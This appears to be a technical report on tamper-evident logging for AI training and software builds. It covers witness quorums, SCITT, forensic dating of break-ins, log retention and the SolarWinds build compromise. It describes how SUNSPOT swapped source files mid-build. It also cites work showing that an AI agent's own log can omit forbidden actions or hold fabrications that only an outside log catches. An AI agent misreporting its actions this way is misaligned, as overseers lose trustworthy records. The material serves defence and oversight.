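If an auditor and a customer compare their tree heads, they find that both cover eight records and carry the same keeper's signature, but have different roots. Anyone can verify that the keeper cheated, and the keeper cannot blame a forger without admitting that it lost control of the signing key. If one tree head covers eight records and the other covers ten, the auditor and customer can demand a consistency proof, which the keeper cannot produce.

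Somebody has to compare the tree heads, however. In Crosby and Wallach's system, the auditors exchange the tree heads they receive from clients. The keeper could also publish each tree head where everybody looks. Certificate Transparency relies on such comparisons after the fact, but Valsorda points out that newer logs have stronger protection because readers can refuse a tree head unless witnesses have signed it.

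### Witnesses and quorums

A witness stores the last tree head it signed for each log. Under the specification *tlog witness*, the log sends the witness its new tree head and a consistency proof. The witness checks the proof against the stored tree head and, if the log has only grown, returns a timestamped signature. The log can attach these signatures to every inclusion proof, so readers can check them offline.

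A witness never reads the records. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* gives the example of a log of firmware, the software built into devices. A witness can verify that nobody has removed an entry from this log, but not that the firmware is legitimate. Because of this limit, a witness needs few resources and can serve many unrelated logs.

An honest witness will not sign two conflicting versions, but the keeper could show each version to a different witness. Readers therefore require signatures from a minimum number of witnesses, called a quorum. If there are seven witnesses and the quorum is five, two conflicting versions need ten signatures in total, so at least three witnesses must sign both. The attack fails if only two witnesses are dishonest. It can succeed with three, who sign both versions while the keeper shows each version to two of the four honest witnesses.

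With n witnesses and a quorum of q, at least 2q − n witnesses must sign both versions. A higher quorum makes cheating harder, but readers then reject good tree heads when too many witnesses are offline.

| Quorum out of seven | Witnesses that must sign both versions | Witnesses that can be offline |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 7 | 7 | 0 |

The calculation assumes that all readers accept the same seven witnesses. If the auditor and the customers trust sets with no witnesses in common, the keeper can show each group a different version of the log without any witness misbehaving. The calculation also assumes that the witnesses are independent. If one company runs three of the seven, that company can help the keeper on its own. An honest witness that loses its stored state may also sign a conflicting version, because it has no earlier state to compare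 it with.

A keeper who maintains only one version of the log can also mislead a reader by showing an old tree head from before an embarrassing record was added. Every signature on the old tree head is valid, but witnesses add the time to their signatures, so a reader can refuse a tree head that no quorum has signed in the past day.

### Witness networks in 2026

Most public witnesses are not yet ready for a log that people's safety or money depends on. Google TrustFabric, the team that develops much of the software for these logs, runs a development witness and a staging witness, which is for trials before production, and is still preparing its production witness. It warns that it may reset the development witness at any time. IPng Networks also runs a testing witness and a staging witness. It has load-tested the staging witness with 50,000 logs and promises to support both until December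 2029, but its production witness has no launch date. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* describes another staging witness, which has "decent odds of encountering bugs" and runs on the same machine as some of the company's production logs.

An earlier network used purpose-built devices called ArmoredWitnesses. According to Transparency.dev, trusted custodians around the world hold 15 of them. But TrustFabric operates them all, so Transparency.dev considers only one reputation to be at stake and calls for more independent operators. In the quorum calculation, the 15 devices protect well against the theft of a few of them but poorly against a mistake or an order at TrustFabric.

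A company that wanted five independent production witnesses today would probably have to recruit some of them itself, such as customers, an insurer or a university. It would not have to show them its records, and it could use existing open-source software. It would still have to persuade outsiders that the witnesses it chose would not do it favours.

### Private logs, public logs and timestamps

Anyone can search a public log for bad entries without asking permission. A public log of training records may expose too much, so a developer might prefer to keep the log private and publish only its tree heads. In the thirty-day example, publishing a 32-byte root every hour would add up to about 23 kilobytes, and the company could no longer rewrite anything older than the last published root.

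An outside notary can hold the hashes instead. *Accountability of Things* (Koisser and Sadeghi, 2023) describes one for large numbers of small devices with unreliable connections. Each device keeps its own log and sends the notary only the hash and time of each record. Every hour, the notary builds a tree in which a record's time determines its position, publishes the root, and discards nearly everything else. It keeps about 8 kilobytes per device per hour, regardless of the number of records, which would come to less than 6 megabytes for one worker over 30 days. This is enough to find out later which fraction of a second contained the altered records. Koisser and Sadeghi report that one server can handle about 700,000 records per second.

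The notary can also give out receipts, which are inclusion proofs for individual records. If worker 7 deletes its record of a message to worker 8, worker 8 can use its receipt to show that the record existed. But the notary cannot restore the deleted text, and in this design everyone has to trust the notary.

Timestamping is an older and simpler method. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991), Haber and Stornetta proposed that a customer send only a document's hash to a service, which returns a signed certificate with the time and never sees the document itself. A dishonest service could backdate a certificate, so they included information from the previous certificate in each new one. To insert a backdated certificate later, the service would have to change certificates that other customers already hold.

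A timestamp shows that a document existed by a certain time, but not that it was the only version. A developer could write ten different accounts of a training run, timestamp them all, and a year later produce whichever one suits it. A log with a single published sequence of tree heads exposes this, but only to someone who can read the whole log and find the other nine accounts.

| Arrangement | What outsiders can check alone | What they need help to check | What it reveals |
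|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamps from outside | That a document they are shown existed by a given time | Whether other versions exist | Almost nothing |
| Private log, published tree heads | That the log has only grown, given consistency proofs | Whether records are missing or false | The size of the log and how fast it grows |
| Public log | That the log has only grown, and what it contains | Whether the entries are true | Every entry |

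### SCITT

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the Internet's technical standards, has generalised Certificate Transparency to other kinds of statement. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) defines SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust). A statement can be a list of a program's components, a test result or a deployment record. The issuer signs it and submits it to a transparency service, a log store with published rules about what it accepts. The service checks the signature, applies its rules, adds the statement to its log and returns a receipt. Anyone with the service's public key can then verify the receipt offline.

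The receipt contains an inclusion proof. In the example from Birkholz and colleagues, the proof for the last statement in a log of eight has three hashes, as in the worked tree above. The service must also register its own rules in the log and apply the latest registered version, so that it cannot quietly relax them for a favoured customer. Auditors must be able to repeat its checks.

SCITT leaves several of the harder decisions to each service's operator. It requires that everyone see the same sequence of statements, but not that witnesses sign the tree heads. Services may protect the log with trusted hardware, agreement among several machines, or cryptographic evidence. Receipts must support inclusion proofs, but consistency proofs are optional. A buyer who cares about split views therefore has to ask how each service prevents them.

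Birkholz and colleagues also allow a service whose signing key has leaked to roll its log back to a point before the leak. A reader with a receipt for a removed entry could not tell the rollback from tampering unless somebody outside the service had recorded when and why it happened.

A receipt proves only that an issuer made a statement, which may be false. Issuers can also register the statements they like and withhold the rest. To address withholding, SCITT specifies that recipients should reject any statement without a receipt from a service they trust. This works for a software package that arrives without a receipt, but not for a training run that the developer never mentions to anyone.

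The architecture became a Proposed Standard in June 2026, together with the receipt format in *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* (Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026). *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026), which would standardize how programs communicate with a service, was still a draft in May 2026. Sigstore's public log of software signatures already does a similar job for many builds.

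### How much an outsider needs to see

Witnesses need only tree heads and consistency proofs, so developers have a weak case for objecting that they would expose trade secrets. SCITT also allows an issuer to register the hash of a statement that is too large or too sensitive to send. But a hash hides a record only if nobody can guess the record. Someone who suspects that a record has the form "training started on 8,192 chips" can hash that sentence with every plausible number until one matches. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random value to each record before hashing it, and revealing that value only to people who are allowed to check the record.

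Even a log that contains only hashes can reveal the order and timing of a company's work. Birkholz and colleagues note that someone who compares a transparency service with the systems around it may learn the order in which a company built, signed and uploaded its products. Similarly, a competitor could guess from a log's growth when a training run began, stopped or restarted. Publishing one root every hour, even when nothing has happened, hides most of this, as long as the published tree head counts the hourly batches and not the records inside them.

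The objection has more force when outsiders want to know whether the records are true, because someone has to read them to find out. The developer could let one auditor read the whole log under a confidentiality agreement, while witnesses ensure that the auditor sees the same log as everyone else. The public would then have to trust the auditor's judgement about the contents, but would not have to trust the developer to leave the log unaltered. If the auditor later came under suspicion, a second one could read the same records and check them against the same tree heads.

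## What investigators can conclude from the surviving records

An auditor who checks a log against its signed tree heads learns whether the keeper has changed or removed anything. After a break-in, investigators also need to know when the intruder got in, which records they can still rely on, and how much work they have to throw away.

### Unaltered, authentic, complete and true

A record is *unaltered* if its content has not changed since it was secured, and *authentic* if it came from the machine it names. A log is *complete* if it contains every event it was supposed to record. A record is *true* if the event happened as described. A valid signature is evidence that the records are unaltered and authentic, but not that they are true or that the log is complete.

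| Property | What supports it | A log that has this property but still misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Hash chains, keys that change with every entry, Merkle trees, append-only storage | A thief sends a forged record with worker 7's stolen credential, and the store keeps the forgery exactly as it arrived |
| Authentic | MACs, signatures, separate credentials for each machine | Worker 7 sends only genuine records, but an intruder has stopped it from recording logins |
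| Complete | Sequence numbers, heartbeats and closing records, but only for records the machine created | Worker 7 reports every training step, but with error figures that an intruder made up |

No mechanism described so far shows that a record is true. For that, investigators have to compare it with other evidence.

Even an uncompromised machine can reliably record only what it can observe. *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates the authenticity of a record from the competence of its source. For example, a scheduler's signed record that it sent a job to worker 7 is good evidence that it sent the job, but poor evidence that worker 7 ran it.

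Investigators have the most trouble establishing completeness, because they cannot tell from a log alone whether it is complete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Yue Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example of an AI agent that keeps a signed, hash-chained log of the emails it sends. The log passes every check and lists three emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway recorded four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that its log did not cover, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the account.

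Yue Zhao and colleagues also prove that a machine's own log is not enough to rule out a forbidden action. They compare two possible histories. In one, a machine takes two permitted actions and logs both. In the other, it also takes a forbidden action and leaves it out. The log is identical in both cases, so someone who reads only the log cannot tell which history occurred. Signatures and outside witnesses don't help, because they cover only the entries that the machine submitted. The same paper cites a preprint in which researchers made 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

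When investigators cannot find a record, they have to work out why. Wu and colleagues distinguish between a record that a search did not return, one that the store does not hold, and one that never reached the store. A record may have arrived on time and then expired under the store's retention rules. There may also be no record because the event never happened. For example, if the scheduler refused a job, no worker has a record of starting it.

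### Finding the last trustworthy record

The last trustworthy record is the latest one that investigators can show was secured before the earliest plausible moment of compromise. They can find it in four steps:

1. Set the earliest moment at which the intruder could plausibly have gained control, given all the evidence.
2. Subtract the tamper window as it was at that moment, including any delay from an outage.
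3. Take the last record from before the resulting time. If the store saved arrival times, also accept any later record that reached it before the moment set in step 1.
4. Treat everything after that as a claim to check against other sources.

Mishra and Sekar explain the subtraction. If an attacker gets root at time t and the tamper window is w, the attacker cannot hide anything that happened before t − w. Some records from the interval w before t may have reached the store in time, and these are unaltered, but others from that period may be missing. Investigators should therefore not assume the log is complete after t − w.

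The store's arrival times are better evidence than the times written in the records, because an intruder with root can put any date on a new record. A record dated day 10 that arrived on day 20 belongs with the records of day 20, unless its tag shows that the machine created it earlier.

If the company stored the full log on its own machines and sent out only hashes, the tamper window includes the time between hashes. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a design that regularly publishes a log's root on a blockchain, and notes that publishing more often shortens the exposed period but does not eliminate it.

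The start of a break-in is the hardest part to date, because the first sign of an intruder shows only that the break-in happened no later than that. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes a spying campaign in which intruders installed a backdoor called BRICKSTORM. They installed one copy after the victim had started to investigate, with a timer that kept it silent until a set date months in the future. Anyone who relied on that copy's first network traffic would have dated its installation months too late.

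Stolen passwords cause a similar problem, since a thief may wait a long time before using one. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) reviews 661 cases the security company handled between November 2024 and October 2025. In 42% of them, investigators knew the attacker had used stolen credentials but not how the attacker had obtained them.

To set an earliest date for the intrusion, investigators need evidence that the intruder could not have had control before then. This could be the date someone last reinstalled the machine from a clean source, or the date the company issued the stolen credential. A backup without the intruder's program is weaker evidence, because the intruder may have been using a different program or machine at the time.

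### Which checkpoint is safe

In the thirty-day example, suppose the log store's first sign of the intruder is a login at the end of day 18, followed within seconds by root access. The run had completed 60,000 steps by then, so the operators might want to restart from the sixtieth checkpoint.

The investigators then find that the login used an access key that the company had issued at the end of day 15, just after the run saved its fiftieth checkpoint, so nobody could have stolen the key earlier. But the thief could have used it at any time in the next three days without leaving a recognisable trace of the attack in the log. If the investigators cannot exclude this, the earliest plausible time of compromise is the end of day 15. At 100,000 steps in 30 days, the run had by then completed 15 × 100,000 / 30 = 50,000 steps.

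| | First sign of the intruder | Earliest plausible compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Time | End of day 18 | End of day 15 |
| Steps completed | 60,000 | 50,000 |
| Latest checkpoint | 60 | 50 |
| Training to repeat | 12 days | 15 days |

The safe return point is therefore step 50,000. Going back there instead of to step 60,000 takes three more days on the whole cluster, but the intruder could have influenced any of the 10,000 steps in between.

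The operators should also check the checkpoint file itself, because it may have been on the cluster's disks until day 41, and an intruder with root could have changed it there. They should compare its hash with the one the store received on day 15. If the store never received a hash, they need to compare the file with another copy that the intruder could not reach.

A tamper window of 5 milliseconds makes no practical difference here. But if the cluster had lost its link to the store for the last hour of day 15, the hash of checkpoint 50 would still have been on the cluster at the earliest time the intruder could have arrived. The operators would then have to return to checkpoint 49, which is 7.2 hours older.

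Step 50,000 is safe only if the intruder got in with the key. An intruder who used another route could have gotten in earlier, and poisoned training data could have affected the model from the first step without any break-in.

### How much a quiet log proves

A log with no sign of an earlier break-in lets investigators rule one out only if the machine was recording the kinds of events that a break-in produces.

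Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) tested this for attacks on the Linux kernel in *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability*, the paper that introduced OmniLog. They collected 164 proof-of-concept exploits (programs that demonstrate a publicly known flaw) from the previous 15 years. They used seven sets of logging rules: five from security standards, one from Microsoft Defender, and one from earlier academic systems. A script extracted the system calls in each exploit and counted how many each set of rules would record.

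| Logging rules | Average share of an exploit's calls recorded | Exploits with no calls recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Academic systems | 15.4% | 11 of 164 |
| MITRE ATT&CK | 14.7% | 60 of 164 |
| NISPOM (US defence contractors) | 12.4% | 77 of 164 |
| Microsoft Defender | 10.2% | 80 of 164 |
| DSS (payment cards) | 10.0% | 122 of 164 |
| OSPP | 9.8% | 77 of 164 |
| STIG | 9.8% | 77 of 164 |

Five of the seven sets would have recorded nothing from more than 40% of the exploits, even though nobody had designed these exploits to avoid logging. A skilled attacker could presumably avoid it more often.

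Investigators can use these figures to estimate how much finding no trace in the log should lower their suspicion. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that the intruder got root before day 15, and the machine used rules that miss 77 of 164 exploits, or 47%. If they find no trace, the chance falls to (0.20 × 0.47) / (0.20 × 0.47 + 0.80), or about 11%. With the academic rules, which miss 7% completely, it would fall to under 2%. This calculation generously assumes that the intruder's method resembles the collected exploits and that investigators would recognise any trace. Many recorded calls are ordinary requests that harmless programs also make, so a trace may be hard to recognise.

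The best rules therefore depend on what investigators want to find out. A single recognisable event is enough to date a break-in, so for this purpose the number of exploits that leave no trace matters more than the average. The academic and MITRE rules have almost the same average, but the MITRE rules miss more than five times as many exploits entirely. Finding out which flaw the attacker used requires many more of the calls, and all seven rule sets do badly at that.

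Adding a few more system calls to the rules would not solve the problem, because the exploits used 146 different ones. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that a machine should record every system call. Doing this with auditd added as much as 261% overhead on the database memcached, and a one-minute test produced 2.2 gibibytes of logs. They report that OmniLog can record every call with an average overhead below 4%. They had an interest in showing that existing rules are inadequate, but the comparison is simple enough for others to repeat.

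The study does not cover the many intruders who need no kernel exploit. In the Sophos cases, 67% of break-ins began with stolen or guessed credentials or some other abuse of identity, and only 16% with an exploited vulnerability. Recording every login, new account and change of permissions takes little space and would help investigators date identity-based break-ins. An operator who cannot record every system call everywhere should at least record these events on all machines, and keep full recording for machines with few system calls or especially valuable contents.

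### Checking the later records

Investigators can use records created after the compromise if they treat them as claims to be tested. Gandhi and colleagues call all such records "worthless", which is a sensible assumption when designing a logger but stricter than an investigation needs. Yue Zhao and colleagues sort claims into supported, contradicted and undecidable, and show that contradicting a claim takes much less evidence than supporting it.

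Suppose the workers' records for days 16 to 18 list only the approved dataset. A single reliable record from the storage server showing that a worker read a different training file would contradict them. To support them, investigators need a storage log that covers every read in those three days, from a server that the intruder did not control. If the server lost an hour of its log, investigators cannot determine whether the workers read only the approved dataset during that hour. Yue Zhao and colleagues argue that reporting a violation in such a case would be a mistake, because the event may be missing only from the records. Investigators should report the lost log as a separate failure.

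The BRICKSTORM investigations show where useful outside evidence can come from. In several cases the intruders had removed their backdoor, but investigators found it in old backup images. The intruders also copied virtual machines (simulated computers) to steal passwords from them. They never switched the copies on, so the security programs inside recorded nothing, but the server that managed the virtual machines logged the copying. In one example, it recorded an administrator's account copying a machine at 03:37 and deleting the copy at 04:05.

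The intruders often controlled the management server too, so an entry from a compromised machine can be true and revealing. Investigators should still look for confirmation, in case the intruders invented it to mislead them.

### How long to keep the records

The operators in the example discover the intrusion on day 41. Records kept for 23 days would barely reach back to the login on day 18, and records kept for 26 days would reach back to when the company issued the key. To check the whole history of checkpoint 50, the investigators need records from day 1, so the minimum retention period is 41 days. In practice it has to be longer, because someone needs time to stop the automatic deletion.

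No operator knows in advance how long an intruder will stay hidden, and published figures vary widely. The median in the Sophos cases was three days. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) reports a global median of 14 days for intrusions that the security firm Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. Mandiant (2026) attributes the rise to a group of intruders who stay hidden for longer, often in network-edge devices that lack the usual monitoring.

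Much of the difference between the two firms probably comes from their customers. In the Sophos data, 84% of organisations had fewer than 1,000 employees, and most cases came from customers whose systems Sophos was already monitoring.

The median length of an intrusion is a poor guide to how long to keep logs, since half of all intrusions last longer. The length also varies with the type of intruder. Kutscher gives a median of 122 days for both espionage and infiltration by North Korean IT workers. The BRICKSTORM intruders stayed hidden for an average of 393 days. Yoder and colleagues report that this was often longer than the victims kept their logs, so evidence of the original break-in was gone. Kutscher warns that the common 90-day retention limit is too short. Some firewalls in the Sophos cases kept their logs for only seven days, or even 24 hours.

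An AI developer that worries mainly about foreign intelligence services should plan for the longer periods. It would have to keep records for about 14 months to cover a 30-day training run and a further 393 days. For a worker that produces 20,000 records per second, this takes about 620 terabytes at auditd's 850 bytes per record, or 18 terabytes at Nitro's 24 bytes. A cheaper policy would be to delete most system-call records after a few months but keep logins, permission changes, job settings and checkpoint hashes for years. Investigators might then still be able to date an old break-in and find a safe checkpoint, even if they could no longer tell exactly how the attacker got root.

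### Gaps and false alarms

Missing records may be a sign of tampering, but logs also lose records by accident, for example when a machine is overloaded, its link fails, or the logging program has a fault. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports tests in which two programs writing to the same log at once silently lost 9.66% of records, and eight lost 31.32%. Some lines were also damaged, and the program that read the log skipped them without reporting it. If a machine numbers its records only after such a loss, the sequence will have no gap to show that records are missing.

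Evidence on how often intruders cause logs to be missing is limited. IT-Online reports that in an earlier Sophos study of cases from January 2022 to mid-2023, logs were missing in nearly 42% of attacks. In 82% of those, or about a third of all the attacks, the attackers had switched off logging or wiped the logs. In the 2026 study, the most common cause of missing logs was that they were unavailable, and retention problems had doubled.

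These figures come from organisations that had been attacked, so they do not apply to a gap on an ordinary day. Suppose a cluster has 1,000 workers and each has one accidental gap a month, for a total of 12,000 a year. If an intruder causes one more, a gap picked at random has about a 1 in 12,000 chance of being the intruder's. An operator who treated every gap as a break-in would constantly be stopping the cluster.

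Operators can reduce false alarms by having each machine count the records it drops and send the count to the store. They can also compare gaps across machines, since a failed network switch usually interrupts many workers at once. A gap on a single worker just after an unusual login deserves immediate attention. An intruder may wait for an outage or cause one, so a plausible innocent explanation does not prove that a gap is innocent. Once investigators know that a machine was compromised, they should assume that any records missing without explanation from around the time of the break-in may have contained evidence.

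Mishra and Sekar believe that detecting tampering is mainly useful as a deterrent, because an intruder who expects an alarm may decide not to delete anything. If an intruder does delete records, analysts have to assume the worst without them and discard the operating system and all the data on the machine.

Deterrence probably works better on spies than on criminals who want quick money. A ransomware gang announces itself anyway and has little reason to care whether someone notices a missing log. Detection is useful even when it doesn't deter an attacker. In the training example, tags that stop matching on day 16 would show that someone was tampering with the machine two days before the first suspicious login. The investigators would then have good reason not to restart from checkpoint 60, even if they recovered none of the deleted records.

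## Recording a software build

A software build usually takes minutes or hours, so people who doubt its records can often run it again and compare the results. Software developers also routinely use tools to sign build records, log signatures publicly and rebuild programs independently. Even so, intruders at SolarWinds in 2020 and TanStack in 2026 got malicious code into releases that passed every signature check.

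### What to record and who should sign it

A build record should let someone trace a released file back to source code that a person approved. This requires hashes at every handover, to match the files leaving one step with those entering the next.

| Step | What to record | Who should sign |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The exact source revision, who approved it and when | The service that hosts the repository |
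| Fetching the source | The revision's hash and a hash of each file | The build platform's control service |
| Fetching dependencies | The name, version and hash of each library, including any from a cache | The server through which all downloads pass |
| Preparing the machine | The hash of the builder image, the disk copy from which the build machine starts | The control service |
| Compiling | The commands, the programs they started and the files those programs read | A logger outside the build's control |
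| Output | The hash of each finished file | The control service, after the build has stopped |
| Release | The hash of the signed file, who requested the signature and when | The signing service |

Each component should sign only what it observed directly. The build script is an unreliable source for the hash of its own output because it runs code from the project and every dependency, and any of that code could report the hash of a different file. The control service, the part of the platform that starts and stops build machines, runs none of the project's code. It waits until the build has stopped and then hashes the file itself.

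The components should send each record to the log store as soon as the step ends, so that an intruder who breaks in during the last step cannot alter the records of earlier steps.

Many build servers save downloaded libraries in a cache and reuse them in later builds. If the record lists only the versions the project requested, nobody can tell whether the cached files were genuine.

### How the SolarWinds intruders changed a build

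SolarWinds sells Orion, a program for managing computer networks. Intruders put a backdoor called SUNBURST into it, and up to 18,000 customers downloaded the affected versions. The company later estimated that the intruders had used the backdoor to hack fewer than 100 of them.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2019 or earlier | The intruders have access to SolarWinds' development environment |
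| September 2019 | Earliest suspicious activity in the company's first timeline |
| October 2019 | The intruders test whether they can insert code into an Orion build |
| 20 February 2020 | They start inserting SUNBURST |
| March to June 2020 | SolarWinds releases the backdoored versions |
| June 2020 | The intruders remove SUNBURST from the company's environment |
| 12 December 2020 | SolarWinds learns of the attack |

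The top row was a late addition. SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* began the timeline in September 2019, and Cybersecurity Dive gives the exact date as the 4th. After about five months of investigation, SolarWinds reported that the intruders had been inside for at least nine months before the October test. It still did not know exactly when or how they first got in. Anyone who used the first timeline to pick a last trustworthy record could have chosen one from the summer of 2019, when the intruders were already inside.

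CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* describes the program that inserted the backdoor. It worked as follows:

1. A scheduled task started SUNSPOT whenever the build server booted.
2. Once a second, SUNSPOT looked for MsBuild.exe, the Microsoft program that runs builds.
3. When it found a copy running, it read the command line from that program's memory to see whether the server was building Orion.
4. It hashed one source file, InventoryManager.cs, and continued only if the file was the version the intruders expected. A mismatch might have broken the build and alerted the developers.
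5. It saved a copy of the original and put the backdoored version in its place before the compiler read it.
6. When MsBuild.exe finished, it restored the original and deleted the copy.

The intruders also surrounded their code with instructions that suppress compiler warnings, to keep warnings about it out of the build log. SolarWinds then signed the resulting program as usual. The signature was valid and correctly showed that the program came from SolarWinds.

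Outsiders who had only the finished program could not tell where the change had happened. ReversingLabs, a security firm, concluded that someone had directly modified the source code (The Hacker News, 2020). SolarWinds later found that its source repository was untouched and the change had happened only in the build environment. The difference matters for the clean-up, because a company that suspects its repository has to review years of commits, while one that suspects its build server has to replace the server and rebuild.

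### What a separate log could have shown at SolarWinds

Suppose SolarWinds had sent all the records in the first table to a store that the intruders could not reach.

| Record | What it could have shown | What it would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Source revision and approvals | The approved code was clean, so the change came later | The swap, which did not touch the repository |
| Dependency hashes | No library had changed | The swap, because the file was SolarWinds' own code |
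| Builder image | An unknown program and scheduled task, if someone hashed the running server's disk | Both, if the record gave only the approved image's name |
| Commands and compiler output | An ordinary build | The swap, which changed neither the command nor the warnings |
| Hashes of source files as the compiler read them | A version of InventoryManager.cs that was not in the repository | Nothing about the swap, if the hashes were honest |
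| File activity on the server | A program replacing and restoring the same source file in every Orion build | The contents of the replacement |
| Output hash and signature | Exactly which files SolarWinds had built and signed | The backdoor inside them |

Most of these records would have been accurate but would not have helped detect the attack. For example, hashing the source folder a minute before the build and a minute after it would have given the correct hash both times. Only records of what happened on the build server while the compiler was running could have helped.

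Microsoft's C# compiler can already record a checksum of every source file it reads, storing the checksums in the debugging file that accompanies the program. A second machine could compare them with the repository after each build. SUNSPOT, as CrowdStrike describes it, did not falsify these checksums. But its developers had studied the Orion build closely and controlled the server, so they could probably have altered the debugging file too if SolarWinds had been making this comparison.

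The store would have been more dependable for reconstructing the attack afterwards. Records of the intruders' arrival on the build server, including the creation of the scheduled task, would have survived the clean-up in June 2020. Investigators recovered SUNSPOT from a disk, but they could not always tell what the intruders had taken. SolarWinds found that the intruders had created and moved files that it believes contained source code, but it could not determine the contents. A log of which files a program had read before it wrote the new ones would have narrowed down what they contained.

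SUNSPOT also kept its own encrypted log, in a file named to look like a log from VMware, a maker of virtual-machine software. The log recorded the date and time of each attempt to insert the backdoor. The encryption key was inside SUNSPOT, so anyone with both the program and the log file could read the log.

SolarWinds would have had to keep its records for a long time, because it learned of the attack 296 days after the intruders started inserting SUNBURST, 465 days after the earliest activity in its first timeline, and almost two years after the earliest activity in its revised timeline. If it had kept records for only 90 days, the oldest ones in December 2020 would have been from mid-September, three months after the intruders removed the backdoor.

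### in-toto and the SLSA levels

in-toto is an open framework for recording the steps of a build and checking that the right parties carried them out in the right order. The project's owner signs a layout, which lists the steps, the key that may sign each one, and the files that should pass between them. Each step then produces a signed record called a link, with the command and the hashes of the files before and after it ran. A verifier checks, for example, that the files entering the compiler are the ones that came out of the repository.

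This catches a file that someone changes between two steps, but SUNSPOT made its change during a step. The in-toto command-line tool hashes the files just before it runs the command and again just after. At SolarWinds, the first hash would have matched the original file, and the second would have revealed the backdoored version only if the tool had read the file before SUNSPOT restored the original.

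in-toto also defines a general format for attestations. A statement has a subject, which is the name and hash of a file, and a predicate, which is a claim about that file. A signed envelope holds the two together. SLSA's provenance attestation is one kind of predicate, and test results or security scans can use others. To check a download, a user's program hashes the file, compares the hash with the subject and verifies the signature. It must then compare the builder and the source repository in the predicate with the ones it expects, because a valid attestation from a stranger's build of a stranger's code also passes the earlier checks. Encryption Consulting, a security company, warns that signed provenance is no protection if nothing verifies it at deployment.

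The current version of SLSA, 1.2, dates from November 2025. SLSA's *Build* track has four levels, which differ mainly in how hard it is to forge the provenance.

| Level | What it requires | What a forger has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Provenance, possibly incomplete or unsigned | Write a false statement |
| 2 | A hosted platform that generates and signs the provenance | Attack the platform, which may be easy |
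| 3 | A hardened platform | Exploit a flaw that is beyond most attackers |

A level 3 platform must stop build runs from influencing one another, even within the same project. It must also prevent user-defined build steps from accessing the secrets used to sign the provenance.

The rule about signing secrets matters because build steps run code from many strangers. If a malicious library's install script can read the signing key, it can send the key to the library's author. The author can then compile a backdoored program elsewhere and sign a provenance statement that names the approved source revision and the official builder. The forged statement will pass every check, and the author can keep forging statements until someone replaces the key. If the script can't reach the key, the library can still damage the build it runs in, but the platform's record of that build will name the real source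 and run. Investigators can then find every release that used the library, if the platform recorded all dependencies.

*From 0 to SLSA Level 3*, a set of slides from an OWASP software security event, recommends leaving the signing decision to "a service the build cannot influence". SignPath sells such a service. It offers SLSA levels 1 to 3 for builds on GitHub Actions, GitHub's build service, but only levels 1 and 2 for TeamCity, another build system. A signing service cannot by itself make up for weak isolation in the system that runs the builds.

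Level 3 would not necessarily have stopped the SolarWinds intruders. It protects the platform from the build steps, whereas SUNSPOT ran on the build server itself. A compromised platform can sign a statement that names the approved revision and leaves out the swap. SLSA claims only that its higher levels make this kind of attack harder. Starting each build on a new machine from a clean image, a common form of hardening, might have helped. The scheduled task would have disappeared after every build, and the intruders would have had to infect the image or the system that started the machines.

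SLSA version 1.2 also has a Source track, which covers the code's history and the controls on changes to it. A developer can use this track to record approvals, the first step in a build. But SLSA rates each program separately from its dependencies, so a level 3 program may contain libraries with no provenance.

### What Rekor adds

A developer who signs releases with a long-lived key has to guard that key for years. Sigstore, an open-source project, replaces it with a key used for only one signing. The build platform gives the job a token that identifies its repository and workflow (the script of automated steps). Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, checks the token and issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that links a new key to that repository and workflow. The job signs the file and discards the key. Rekor, Sigstore's public log, records the signature, the certificate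 and the file's hash.

Rekor is a Merkle-tree log, so outsiders can check that its operators have not removed entries. If users accept only signatures that are in Rekor, a thief who signs a program with a project's identity has to leave a public entry, which the project can find by searching the log for signatures it did not make. The log also records the hash of each release, so a developer who later replaces a file cannot hide the change.

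None of this depends on what happened during the build. If SolarWinds had used Rekor, the log would have held an entry for each backdoored version, signed by SolarWinds at the expected time. Someone watching for unauthorised signatures would have found none. In December 2020, the entries would have given customers an independent list of the releases they needed to check.

### Building the program twice

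A build is reproducible if anyone who uses the same source code, tools and instructions gets the same file, bit for bit. A second machine can then build the program independently and compare hashes. This check works even if the first machine is compromised. A clean machine building Orion in February 2020 would have compiled the real InventoryManager.cs and produced a different program from the one on the compromised server. SolarWinds could have discovered the swap before releasing the first backdoored version.

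Most builds are not reproducible without some work. Compilers may insert the current time or the name of a folder into the program, and files may go into an archive in a different order each time. Any of these differences changes the hash, so a developer has to remove them all before a mismatch can indicate tampering. An early draft of SLSA listed reproducible builds under a fourth level. Version 1.2 has no fourth level, although Encryption Consulting says one is planned.

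The second machine also has to be independent of the first. The intruders had persistent access to SolarWinds' development environment, and if the same administrator's password had worked on both machines, they could have installed SUNSPOT on both. SolarWinds now builds its software in three environments, with separate credentials and changing build systems, and compares the results. Two environments are enough to detect a mismatch, and a third helps locate its source. The source is probably the environment whose result differs from the other two, unless the intruder controls both of those.

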